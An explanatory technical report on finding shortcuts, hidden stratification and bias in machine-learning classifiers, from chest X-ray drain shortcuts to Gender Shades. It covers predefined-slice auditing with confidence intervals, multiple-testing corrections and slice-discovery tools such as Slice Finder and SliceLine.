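# Finding shortcuts and bias in machine learning models with predefined slices and unsupervised discovery

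## What slices, shortcuts and biases are

A machine learning model with high average accuracy can still fail badly on one kind of input, or get answers right by relying on a cue that does not hold in other data. Auditors look for these faults mainly by scoring the model on groups of data chosen in advance, or by running an algorithm that searches for problem groups nobody has listed.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a neural network that reads chest X-rays for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The network's AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, was 0.87 over the whole test set. Some of the patients with pneumothorax had a chest drain, a tube that doctors put in to treat the condition. The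 AUC was 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on those without one. The network therefore did worse on untreated patients, for whom a pneumothorax can be fatal, than on patients who had already been diagnosed. Because 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected performance on treated patients.

AUC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The network gives every film a score, and a hospital has to pick a threshold above which a film counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more true cases and raises more false alarms. The curve plots the share of true cases caught against the share of negative films wrongly flagged, over all thresholds, and the AUC is the area beneath it. It also has a simpler reading, as a probability (with ties counting half):

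AUC = P(score of a random positive film > score of a random negative film)

The AUC thus depends only on how the network ranks the films. It is also an average over the positive films, so a large group dominates it. If both groups of pneumothorax films were ranked against the same negatives, the overall AUC would be 0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.77, or about 0.91. The published figure is 0.87, so the three AUCs were probably not computed against the same negatives. The calculation still shows that a network can rank a fifth of the positive films poorly with little effect on the overall AUC.

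The study dates from 2019 and is the running example. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) builds on the same case, using training sets in which 75% of the pneumothorax films contain a drain.

### The terms

A *slice* is a subset of the data whose members share a characteristic that a person can name, such as "pneumothorax films without a drain". A *predefined slice* is one that the auditor fixes before seeing the model's results, using a recorded or annotated attribute. An *error slice* is one on which the model does markedly worse than on the rest of the data; some papers call it a "blindspot". *Slice discovery* is an automatic search for error slices, run without being given the attributes that define them.

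The chest X-ray dataset had labels for 14 conditions but not for drains, so scoring the model by label did not reveal the split between treated and untreated patients. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this *hidden stratification*, where a labelled class contains unlabelled subsets that affect training, measured performance and, in medicine, patients.

A *spurious correlation* is a link in the data between a cue and a label that need not hold elsewhere. The link can be real, as it is between drains and pneumothorax, because doctors use drains to treat it. A survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), defines the term formally. A task maps input features to a target, and some of those features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Any correlation between the target and a feature outside this relevant set is spurious. What counts as spurious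 therefore depends on the model's purpose. For a program that counts patients under treatment, the drain would be the relevant feature. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world, like the drain, from those that come from how the data was collected, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of one kind of bird.

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data and that the model uses to make decisions, even though it is not what the task is about. A spurious correlation is a property of the data, and it becomes a shortcut only when a model uses it. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) describes the mechanism formally. Let x be the input, y the label and z a cue inside x. If P(y | z) ≈ P(y | x) on the training data, a model that computes only some function g(z) gets nearly as low a training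 loss as one that uses everything in x, so the loss does not distinguish them. The model that uses only z makes more errors on new data where P(y | z) has changed. Models often settle on the cue because it is easier to learn. For example, a chest drain is easier to see than a small pneumothorax, which may show only as a faint line.

Many papers call this behaviour the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic at public shows in Germany in the early twentieth century. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to small, unintended changes in the questioner's posture and expression. Pfungst in effect compared two slices. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when he could not.

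Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied the name Clever Hans to machine learning models. They compared two image classifiers, a neural network and an older type built on Fisher vectors, on a public set of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test accuracy on horses. A heatmap of the pixels behind the older classifier's decisions highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner of certain pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one. Cutting the tag out weakened the older classifier's "horse" decision but left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

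*Bias* has so many meanings in this literature that the 2024 survey describes it only informally, and some papers use the word for a spurious correlation in a dataset. From here on, this report uses it more narrowly to mean a systematic shift in a model's decisions caused by an attribute of the input. For example, a drain biases a model if adding it to the same chest X-ray raises the pneumothorax score. Measuring a bias does not show whether it is unfair, which requires a separate judgement.

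An *embedding* is the list of numbers a network uses to represent an input, and similar inputs have embeddings that lie close together. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) compared image models that turn a chest X-ray into a list of between 512 and 1,536 numbers, from which a very simple classifier can learn to detect disease. Many discovery algorithms search embeddings for groups of neighbouring inputs on which the model makes many errors.

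### A weak group, a cue and a shifted decision

An auditor may be looking for a group the model handles badly, a cue it relies on, or an attribute that shifts its decisions. The drain case seems to involve all three, which makes them easy to confuse.

A group can become an error slice without any shortcut, because its training examples are scarce or mislabeled. A longer version of the drain study, which Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues published at a conference in 2020 under the same title, includes an experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 20 classes with five subclasses each. The team trained a network to predict only the 20 classes. When they removed 75% of the mountain pictures from the training data, accuracy on mountains fell from 0.90 to 0.71, while accuracy on the whole class of outdoor scenes fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. Giving a quarter of the mountain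 pictures a wrong class label had a similar effect.

Conversely, a model can rely on a cue and have no group on which it performs poorly. Suppose every chest X-ray with a pneumothorax in a test set also showed a drain, and no other X-ray did. A network that detected only drains would score an AUC of 1, and no slice of that test set would show poor performance. The horse classifier was a milder case, since its test pictures came from the same collection as its training pictures and carried the same tags.

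The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 therefore does not by itself prove that the network used the drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that radiologists often miss small untreated pneumothoraces because they are subtle, so part of the gap may be due to difficulty. Later work makes difficulty a weaker explanation, at least for other models. Li and colleagues tested eight pretrained image models on only the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces, which removes much of the difference in size. With simple classifiers on top of the frozen embeddings, the best models detected about 96% of these cases when a chest tube was present, but all eight did no better than guessing when there was no tube. The same team also had models outline the collapsed area, a task in which a tube is no help. The best-performing model did slightly better on the films without a tube (an overlap score of 0.308 against 0.248),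 which would be surprising if those films were simply harder.

Changing the image gives more direct evidence. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to erase the pneumothorax from chest X-rays while keeping the drain. They had to mark the drain as a region that must not change, because the generator had learned the same correlation and tended to erase both. The classifier still predicted a pneumothorax in the edited X-rays. Each original and its edited version form a *counterfactual pair*, two versions of an input that differ, as far as possible, only in the attribute being tested.

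A drain shortcut is not inevitable. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial system trained to detect 124 findings. Its AUC for ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981, and its AUC on patients without a drain was no worse within the study's margin of 0.05. Only 65 of the ordinary pneumothoraces in the test had no drain. The team, which included company staff as well as Oakden-Rayner, credits the detailed training labels but says the system's already high accuracy may also explain the result.

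Estimates also depend on how the drains were labelled. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, found that five of six models trained on paired images and text did better on films with drains. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained simple classifiers on the image part of one of those six and measured a much smaller gap than in 2019, 0.840 with drains against 0.812 without. But an automatic detector had labelled the drains in the films without pneumothorax, and when the team looked at five films themselves, three labelled "no drain" had one.

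An attribute can also shift a model's decisions when every group has the same AUC, because the AUC depends only on how the scores are ranked. Two of the models that Sourget and colleagues tested gave every film a probability close to 0.5 and still had acceptable AUCs, probably because the films stayed in the right order. If one scanner's images raised every pneumothorax score by the same small amount, the AUC on that scanner's films would not change, but more of its patients would cross the threshold and go on to further tests. The scanner would also not count as a shortcut if it were equally common among sick and healthy patients in the training data.

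The presence of an attribute in a model's embeddings does not show that it affects the model's predictions. Sourget and colleagues trained small networks on the six models' embeddings to recover patient attributes. The networks recovered sex with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.97, and race and age somewhat less well. The team warns that this is not enough to conclude that the models use those attributes when they diagnose.

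### Three ways of looking for hidden groups

The drain study compared three ways of finding hidden subsets. One, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call schema completion, is to list the subclasses beforehand and label the test data with them. On CIFAR-100, which already has subclass labels, performance on the worst subclass could fall more than 30 points below performance on its class. To check whether the differences were due to chance in small samples, the team shuffled the subclass labels within each class, and the variance between subclasses dropped by 66% on average.

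They then examined a network with an AUC of 0.994 on hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. It caught 98.1% of fractures overall, but 91.1% of those in one uncommon location (cervical fractures) and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. The gaps were statistically clear in the share of fractures caught at the chosen threshold, but not in the AUC. The differences were larger on MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". The AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for X-rays showing implanted metal and 0.76 for those showing degenerative joint disease. Implanted metal was the rarest of the three subclasses examined but is very easy to see on an X-ray. Only 60% of the degenerative cases had been labelled abnormal in the original data.

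Listing subclasses lets a profession agree in advance on what developers must report, but any subclass missing from the list goes untested. Labelling every plausible subclass can also take too long to be practical, and new treatments or diseases can make the list out of date.

The drain finding came from the second approach, error auditing, in which a person looks for patterns in the model's mistakes. The team took a ready-made network for a public collection of 112,120 chest films from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed its false positives and false negatives and noticed that pneumothoraces without drains were very common among the missed cases. A radiologist labeled the test set for drains only after this review, which made it possible to compare miss rates with and without drains. At a threshold that wrongly flags half of the negative films, the network missed 1% of the pneumothoraces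 with drains and 15% of those without.

Such an audit needs no list and takes less work than labelling everything, since the auditor follows up only the patterns that look worrying. But the auditor has to notice those patterns, and a rare subset that the model nearly always gets wrong may contribute too few errors for anyone to notice. The team is particularly concerned about this.

The third approach hands the search to an algorithm. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means clustering, which divides points into k groups by assigning each point to the nearest group centre, moving each centre to the mean of its points, and repeating. The points were the embeddings of all test images in one class, taken from just before the network's final output. The procedure ran as follows:

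1. Cluster the class with k set to 2, 3, 4 and 5.
2. For each k, consider only clusters with more than 100 images and keep the two whose error rates differ most.
3. Of the resulting pairs, return the one whose centres lie farthest apart.

The team then checked how much of each already known subclass had landed in the high-error and the low-error cluster.

| Class | Subclass | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster | Share of whole class |
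|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, pneumothorax | Chest drain | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100, carnivores | Bear | 36% | 6% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100, outdoor scenes | Forest | 36% | 8% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100, household objects | Lamp | 28% | 12% | 20% |
| MURA, abnormal | Implanted metal | 29% | 26% | 11% |
| MURA, abnormal | Degenerative disease | 12% | 8% | 43% |

This worked on the chest X-rays, where drains appeared in 84% of the low-error cluster and only 17% of the high-error one. An auditor comparing them would have had a good chance of spotting the difference. It failed on MURA, where the two clusters had nearly equal shares of films showing metal. Degenerative disease, the subclass with the worst AUC, made up 43% of the abnormal cases but was scarce in both clusters, so an auditor reading them would have seen few examples of it.

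Clustering can separate groups only if the embedding already keeps them apart, and a person has to look at the clusters and name what their members share. The test also favored the method, because the team already knew about the drains when they examined the clusters. They call their method a first attempt, and it is much simpler than later clustering methods. They leave open whether such clusters would help anyone find a subclass that was not already known.

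## How to score a model on slices chosen in advance

An auditor who already knows which groups matter can score the model on each of them directly. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the attributes, such as sex, scanner type or the presence of a chest drain.
2. Obtain a value of each attribute for every test example.
3. Compute the metric separately on each slice.
4. Attach an interval to each score, to show how far chance could have moved it.
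5. Correct for the number of slices compared.
6. Report the gaps along with the size of each slice.

### Attributes and labels

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of this kind, tested commercial software that predicts a person's gender from a photograph. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese service. The audit defined its slices by gender and skin type. Skin type can affect such software because camera settings often suit lighter skin and expose darker skin badly.

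Existing test sets had too few people in the slices of interest. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of one US government benchmark of 500 public figures, or about 22 people. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, about 271 of them darker-skinned women. Three annotators labelled every portrait, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type, using a six-point scale. The researchers then merged the six points into "lighter" and "darker", so that a label one point off would rarely change someone's group.

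When labelling by hand would take too long, a model can do it instead, though less accurately. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP, a network that measures how well a caption fits an image, to label 202,599 celebrity photographs for attributes such as hats and beards. The classifier under test had to recognise that each photograph showed a person. Its error rate on women with hats was 69% according to the dataset's own annotations, but 38% according to CLIP's labels.

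Wrong labels dilute a slice with images from outside it. Suppose half of the images that CLIP labels "woman with a hat" show something else, and the classifier errs on 6% of those. The measured error rate would be 0.5 × 69% + 0.5 × 6%, or about 38%. An auditor who knows how often the labels are right can undo the dilution. Let o be the error rate on images labelled as belonging to the slice and r the error rate on the rest, and let p and q be the shares of those two sets of labels that are correct. Then

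true error rate = (q × o − (1 − p) × r) / (p + q − 1)

Gannamaneni and colleagues estimated the label accuracy by checking 60 images per attribute by hand, and their corrected figure for women with hats was 61%. The formula assumes that the classifier errs equally often on images that CLIP labels correctly and incorrectly, but they found that this was not always true. For people with hats and no beard, the corrected figure was 69%, while the true rate was 51%. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that uses a large language model to label data for a slicing criterion the user defines. Checking a sample of its labels by hand also makes sense.

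### The score and its interval

Overall error rates in *Gender Shades* ran from 6.3% to 12.1%. The four slices looked very different:

| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Slicing by one attribute at a time would have understated the problem. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people, but 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

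If a model is right on a share p of n independent examples, the 95% interval around p is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 90% accuracy, the interval is about ±6 points with 100 examples and ±2 points with 1,000. Halving the interval takes four times as many examples. IBM's error rate on darker-skinned women is 34.7% ± 5.7 points. With the 22 women in the older benchmark, the interval would have been about ±20 points.

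The gap between two slices should have its own confidence interval. If the slices share no examples, the half-width of that interval is the square root of the sum of the two slices' squared half-widths. IBM's error rate for darker-skinned men was 12.0% ± 3.6 points, so the gap between darker-skinned women and men is 22.7 ± 6.7 points. Checking only whether the two slices' intervals overlap is too strict, because the slices can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap a little.

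The simple formula is unreliable near 0% and 100% and in tiny slices. IBM's 0.3% error rate for lighter-skinned men is about one error in 385 people, and the formula puts the lower end of the interval below zero. Wilson's interval, which always stays between 0 and 100%, runs from about 0.05% to 1.5%. *Model Slicing for Responsible AI* (Godfrey, Golab and colleagues, 2025) illustrates slicing with an invented table of 16 loan applicants, on which a model is right for 81% of applicants overall and for two of the four European men (50%). An exact interval for two out of four runs from 7% to 93%, so a real audit with those numbers would show almost nothing about the model's accuracy for European men.

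*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues, 2022) advises choosing the sample size before collecting data, for instance based on the widest confidence interval the auditor can accept. If the expected accuracy is 90%, an interval of ± 2 percentage points requires about 860 examples from the slice. If the slice makes up 1% of cases, a random sample would need about 86,000 examples to include that many, so it usually takes less work to seek out extra examples from the slice.

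For metrics whose confidence interval has no simple formula, such as the AUC, auditors use the bootstrap. They draw a new test set of the same size from the old one, at random and with replacement, and recompute the metric. They repeat this a few hundred times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Where one patient contributes several images, the auditor should draw patients rather than individual images, because the model tends to get images of the same patient all right or all wrong.

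Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, used 200 bootstrap samples to evaluate a network that classifies mammogram patches as normal or suspicious enough to need follow-up. The test set held 13,390 patches from 5,404 patients. Recall, the share of suspicious patches the network caught, was 0.927 ± 0.008 overall but 0.810 ± 0.040 for architectural distortion, in which the tissue is pulled out of its usual pattern. For the 118 suspicious patches that proved to be cancer, recall was 0.938 ± 0.063, an interval too wide to show whether the network catches cancers more or less often than other findings.

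The choice of metric matters as much as the choice of slice. In the invented loan table, the model is right about every woman, but declined women would need their incomes to rise by an average of 45.2 (in the table's units) to get a loan, compared with 24.9 for declined men. An auditor who measured only accuracy would see no disadvantage for women.

### Correcting for the number of slices

A test at the 5% level flags a slice with no real gap one time in twenty. If no slice has a real gap, the chance of at least one false alarm over m independent tests is 1 − 0.95^m, which is 34% for eight slices and 92% for fifty. An auditor who tests fifty such slices should expect two or three false alarms.

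The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With fifty slices, each needs a p-value of 0.001 or lower, where the p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there is no real one. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even when slices overlap and the tests are not independent. However, the correction also misses more real gaps, because a gap must now be about 3.3 standard errors wide to count, instead of 2. A small slice with a serious problem may not reach that threshold.

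The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure allows some false alarms but limits their share of the findings. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m. The slices ranked 1 to k count as findings. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of the findings are false alarms on average. This procedure suits a first screening whose findings will be checked further, while Bonferroni is better suited to a public accusation, where one false alarm does damage.

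The mammography study shows how much the choice matters. After adjusting for other attributes, Woo and colleagues published 22 p-values, 14 for missed abnormalities and 8 for false positives. Seven of them are 0.05 or lower:

| Rank | Attribute | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Architectural distortion (misses); two highest density classes (false positives) | below 0.001 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 to 0.0068 |
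| 4 | Mass (fewer misses) | 0.010 | 0.0023 | 0.0091 |
| 5 | Benign biopsy (fewer misses) | 0.011 | 0.0023 | 0.0114 |
| 6 | Asymmetry (fewer misses) | 0.040 | 0.0023 | 0.0136 |
| 7 | "Other" race compared with White (fewer misses) | 0.050 | 0.0023 | 0.0159 |

Three findings remain significant under the Bonferroni correction and five under Benjamini-Hochberg. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the finding at rank 4, even though it exceeds its own limit, because the finding at rank 5 passes. The difference by race, which the study's abstract reports as a higher risk of misses for White patients, is not significant under either correction. The result also depends on which tests are grouped into one family. If misses and false positives are treated as separate families, only three findings remain under Benjamini-Hochberg too. An auditor should therefore define the families before looking at the results.

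### Attributes that overlap

A performance gap on a slice does not show which attribute causes it. Breast density differs between racial groups and falls with age, so a network that performs poorly on dense tissue will seem to perform poorly on certain ages and races.

Woo and colleagues handled this with logistic regression, which models the odds of an error from all the attributes at once. Each attribute gets an odds ratio, the factor by which it multiplies the odds of an error when the other attributes stay the same. When attributes were compared one at a time, several age and race groups differed from their reference group in false positives. In the joint model, none of these groups differed, but the two highest density classes still had odds ratios of 2.4 and 3.9 relative to the lowest. For misses, architectural distortion had an odds ratio of 2.6.

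The density result looks solid, but the comparison between the one-at-a-time tests and the joint model is weaker than it seems. The one-at-a-time p-values come from t-tests on the bootstrap results, which treat resamples of one test set as if they were separate experiments. More resampling would shrink those p-values even with no new patients. The same tests gave p = 0.575 for missed architectural distortions, even though this was by far the largest gap in recall in the study. Some of the age and race differences that disappeared in the joint model may never have been real.

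If women in one group get more false alarms because they have denser breasts on average, adjusting for density shrinks the measured gap, but the women still get those false alarms. An audit should therefore report both the raw gap, which shows what happens to the group, and the adjusted gap, which helps show where to look for a remedy.

Buolamwini and Gebru handled a similar problem by restricting the data. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones, so image quality could have explained the gap in error rates. The South African portraits had resolution comparable to the European ones and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. On those 437 portraits, Microsoft, Face++ and IBM still misclassified 23.8%, 36.0% and 33.1% of darker-skinned women, and no lighter-skinned women. The subset included only about 27 lighter-skinned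 women, so the zeros are compatible with true error rates of around 10%. They conclude that image quality does not fully explain the gap, and that skin colour may not be the whole cause either, since it may correlate with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

### Searching combinations of recorded attributes

With dozens of attributes there are far too many combinations to inspect by hand, and several programs search them automatically. Slice Finder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) describe in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, works on tables of data. A slice is a set of conditions such as "sex = male and education = doctorate", with numbers such as age cut into ranges. The program compares the model's average loss, a penalty that grows as the model puts less probability on the right answer, inside and outside each slice. It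 applies Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to differ in size and variance, and also computes an effect size:

effect size = √2 × (mean loss inside − mean loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

Effect size matters because even a trivial gap can be statistically significant in a large dataset. On 30,000 census records, a model that predicted whether people earned over $50,000 had an average loss of 0.41 for men and 0.22 for women, an effect size of 0.28. For the roughly 400 people with doctorates, the average loss was 0.56 and the effect size was 0.33.

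Slice Finder first tests slices defined by one condition and lists those that pass both tests as findings. It adds another condition to the rest and tests again, until it has found as many slices as the user asked for. Because the number of tests isn't known in advance, it uses a correction called alpha-investing, which starts with a set amount of permitted error, uses some of it on each test and regains some with each finding.

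Slice Finder never looks inside a slice it has already flagged, so a mildly weak large group can hide a much worse small one. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, raise this objection and replace the two tests with a single score:

score = α × (slice error / overall error − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / slice size − 1)

Here n is the number of examples in the whole dataset, and both errors are averages per example. The first part raises the score for a high relative error, and the second lowers it for a small slice. The whole dataset scores 0. The user sets α between 0 and 1 to weight error against size.

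Suppose a model has an overall error rate of 10% on 10,000 examples. Slice A has 1,000 examples and a 30% error rate, and slice B has 100 examples and a 60% error rate. With α = 0.95, the value used in most of the published experiments, SliceLine gives A a score of 1.45 and B a score of −0.20. With α = 0.99, A scores 1.89 and B scores 3.96, so B ranks above A. With α = 0.5, both scores are negative and SliceLine would report neither slice. Because the results depend on α, an auditor should try several values of α.

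SliceLine is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring slices, up to the number of conditions the user allows. Adding a condition can only shrink a slice and its total error, so the program can calculate the best score that any narrower version of a slice could reach and skip all the narrower versions if that score is too low. On a cluster of computers, it searched combinations of up to six conditions in 192 million rows of advertising data in under 45 minutes. It has no significance test, but Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that a minimum slice size (by default 1% of the data, and at least 32 examples) and manual inspection make false discoveries unlikely. That seems optimistic for small datasets, because a search over thousands of slices picks out the ones that look worst by chance.

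AFISP is a method for finding patient subgroups on which a model performs poorly. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) applied it to a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using 60,998 hospital stays and 91 features the team had selected, mostly other illnesses. Using only those features, AFISP first finds the fraction of patients on whom the model does worst. The model's AUC was 0.986 on all patients and 0.919 on the worst 5%. A second algorithm then learned rules of up to three conditions that distinguish the worst 10% of patients from the rest. Finally, the team tested each rule, using the Holm-Bonferroni correction (a stepwise version of Bonferroni that misses fewer real gaps) and a minimum effect size.

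Thirteen subgroups remained, nine of them defined by more than one condition. Among these thirteen, the model performed worst on patients with both anemia and nonspecific lung disease, with an AUC of 0.81 on 562 patients. Slice Finder flagged 748 slices on the same data, including all thirteen, but many contained largely the same patients under different descriptions. In a simulation with one planted weak subgroup, Slice Finder found it in about 95% of runs and AFISP found it in 83%, though AFISP was much faster with many features. The weakest of the thirteen findings need caution because, as in the mammography study, the test treats bootstrap resamples as independent data. For example, the subgroup with lung disease and no infection has a published p-value below 0.0001, even though its interval of 0.90 to 0.95 includes the team's threshold of 0.944.

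The slices from all three programs still count as predefined, because the auditor's choice of attributes fixes the list of possible slices and the program only ranks them. "Anemia and nonspecific lung disease" may come as a surprise, but the program could find it only because someone had included both conditions among the 91 features. If a chest X-ray dataset has no column for drains, none of these programs can report a drain slice.

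### The case for chosen slices

A predefined slice has a name, so people can act on it. Subbaswamy and colleagues retrained their model with more patients from the worst subgroup, and its AUC rose both on that subgroup and overall. The slice's definition also stays the same when the model changes, whereas a group that an algorithm builds from one model's errors may not appear among the next model's errors. Chung and colleagues point out that their search can compare two versions of a model if it uses the difference between the two versions' losses instead of a single model's loss. A developer can then check whether an update makes performance worse on any slice, even if the average improves.

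*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), the follow-up to *Gender Shades*, ran the same portraits through new versions of the three products in August 2018. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The paper also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's error rate was 8.66% overall and 31.37% for darker-skinned women. Kairos, a smaller company, had error rates of 6.60% overall and 22.50% for darker-skinned women.

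But the companies knew which portraits the auditors had used, so part of the improvement may be specific to those portraits. Homeyer and colleagues recommend using a test set only once on a finished product and, ideally, never publishing it. An auditor can keep the comparison fair by using the same slice definitions in each round but collecting new examples.

Fixed definitions also let rules refer to specific slices. A regulator can require, for example, that the lower end of the interval for recall exceed 0.90 on every listed slice. In its 2021 requirements for pathology software, the US Food and Drug Administration expects developers to divide test sets by medical characteristics, patient demographics and scanning equipment, and to measure performance separately on each subset. Homeyer and colleagues note that the rules in force in 2022 did not specify how large or diverse a test set must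 be.

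## Why chosen slices miss failures nobody listed

A score on a predefined slice is an average over everything that the slicing attribute leaves out. If the cases in a slice also belong to groups that nobody recorded, then

accuracy on the slice = sum over those groups of (the group's share of the slice × accuracy on the group within the slice)

The auditor sees only overall accuracy. A small group on which the model performs very badly barely lowers that figure, and if the group makes up the same share of every slice, it lowers each slice's accuracy by the same amount.

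Suppose a test set has 10,000 cases. The model gets 40% accuracy on an unrecorded group of 300 and 95% on the other 9,700. Overall accuracy is 0.03 × 40% + 0.97 × 95%, or 93.35%. If the group is spread evenly over sex, age, scanner and every other recorded attribute, it makes up 3% of each slice, and the model scores 93.35% on all of them, apart from chance variation. The auditor would report no gaps, because no column identifies the 300 cases. More data would not help, since 300 cases are already enough to measure the group's accuracy to within about 5.5 points.

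Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) created this situation deliberately in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*. They added two artifacts to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and a set of bright vertical lines, and trained networks to detect an enlarged heart. In training, each artifact appeared on 60%, 70% or 80% of the positive films and on 40%, 30% or 20% of the negative ones. In the test set, each appeared on half the films, independently of the other and of the diagnosis. The team then treated the lines as a recorded attribute and the tag as unrecorded. Slicing by the lines revealed a gap that grew with the strength of the correlation, but it missed the much larger gaps caused by the tag. A clustering algorithm that was given no labels for either artifact found groups whose accuracy matched that of the hidden groups.

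### Leakage through recorded attributes

It would be too strong to say that predefined slices find only the failures somebody anticipated. Hidden groups are rarely spread evenly, and a recorded attribute that correlates with one can give it away. In the example, if accuracy on the hidden group and on everyone else is the same inside and outside the slice, then

gap between the slice and the rest of the data = 55 points × (hidden group's share of the slice − its share of the rest)

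For a slice of 1,000 cases this gives:

| Hidden group's share of the slice | Accuracy on the slice | Accuracy on the other 9,000 | Gap, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (evenly spread) | 93.35% | 93.35% | 0 ± 1.6 points |
| 5% | 92.3% | 93.5% | 1.2 ± 1.7 points |
| 12% | 88.4% | 93.9% | 5.5 ± 2.0 points |
| 30% (all 300 cases) | 78.5% | 95.0% | 16.5 ± 2.6 points |

At 5%, the gap is too small to distinguish from noise. At 12% it is clear, but it is only a tenth of the true 55 points and doesn't identify the hidden group. It does narrow the search, because the hidden group accounts for 72 of the model's 116 errors on that slice (62%), compared with 27% of its errors on the whole test set. Someone who reads through the slice's errors therefore has a much better chance of noticing what they share.

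*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case of such leakage in networks that detect pneumothorax. These networks had repeatedly performed differently on men and women, for unknown reasons. The gap persisted when the training data contained equal numbers of each, and an earlier study had ruled out breast shadows. The team suspected chest drains. In one of their two datasets, 23.0% of the men without pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women without it. A network that treats a drain as a sign of pneumothorax would therefore raise the scores of a larger share of these men than of these women. On a test set with the natural distribution of drains, the difference in AUC between the sexes was significant (p < 0.001). When the team made drains equally common in both sexes, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). That result, from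 ten resampled splits, does not show that the gap was gone, but the networks also gave higher scores to films with drains regardless of the patient's sex or diagnosis, which fits the explanation.

An auditor whose data had a column for sex but none for drains would have found this failure and probably misinterpreted it. Balancing the sexes in the training data, the obvious remedy, had already failed to fix it.

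The real cause can also be another recorded attribute, as breast density may have been in the mammography study. In *Intersectional Disentangling of Temporal and Acquisition Bias in Fetal Ultrasound*, Elgebaly, Fournel and colleagues (2026) studied a network that estimates fetal weight from ultrasound images. Its error depended more on the time left until birth than on pixel spacing, the physical distance that one pixel covers. The two are linked because sonographers widen the field of view for larger, later fetuses. Error also varied noticeably with pixel spacing, which on its own would suggest a problem with how the images were taken. With pixel spacing held fixed, the average error rose from about 5.5% for scans less than 22 days before delivery to about 8.4% for scans more than 54 days before. Error varied by only about one point across pixel spacings when the time was held fixed.

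Much of the time effect may come from errors in the reference weights rather than from the network. Nobody can weigh a fetus at the time of the scan, so its weight is estimated from birth weight using an average growth curve, and the estimate becomes less reliable as the interval between scan and birth grows. A standard formula with no learned image features showed the same pattern, though less steeply. The team could separate the effect of time from that of pixel spacing only because the dataset contained both dates and pixel spacings.

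### Longer lists of attributes

Recording more attributes helps with any failure that one of the new attributes happens to mark, but the number of possible slices soon outgrows the data. With 20 yes/no attributes, a slice can require "yes", require "no" or ignore each one, which gives 3^20 combinations, or about 3.5 billion. About a million of these (2^20) specify all 20 attributes, and a test set of 10,000 cases leaves at least 99% of that million empty.

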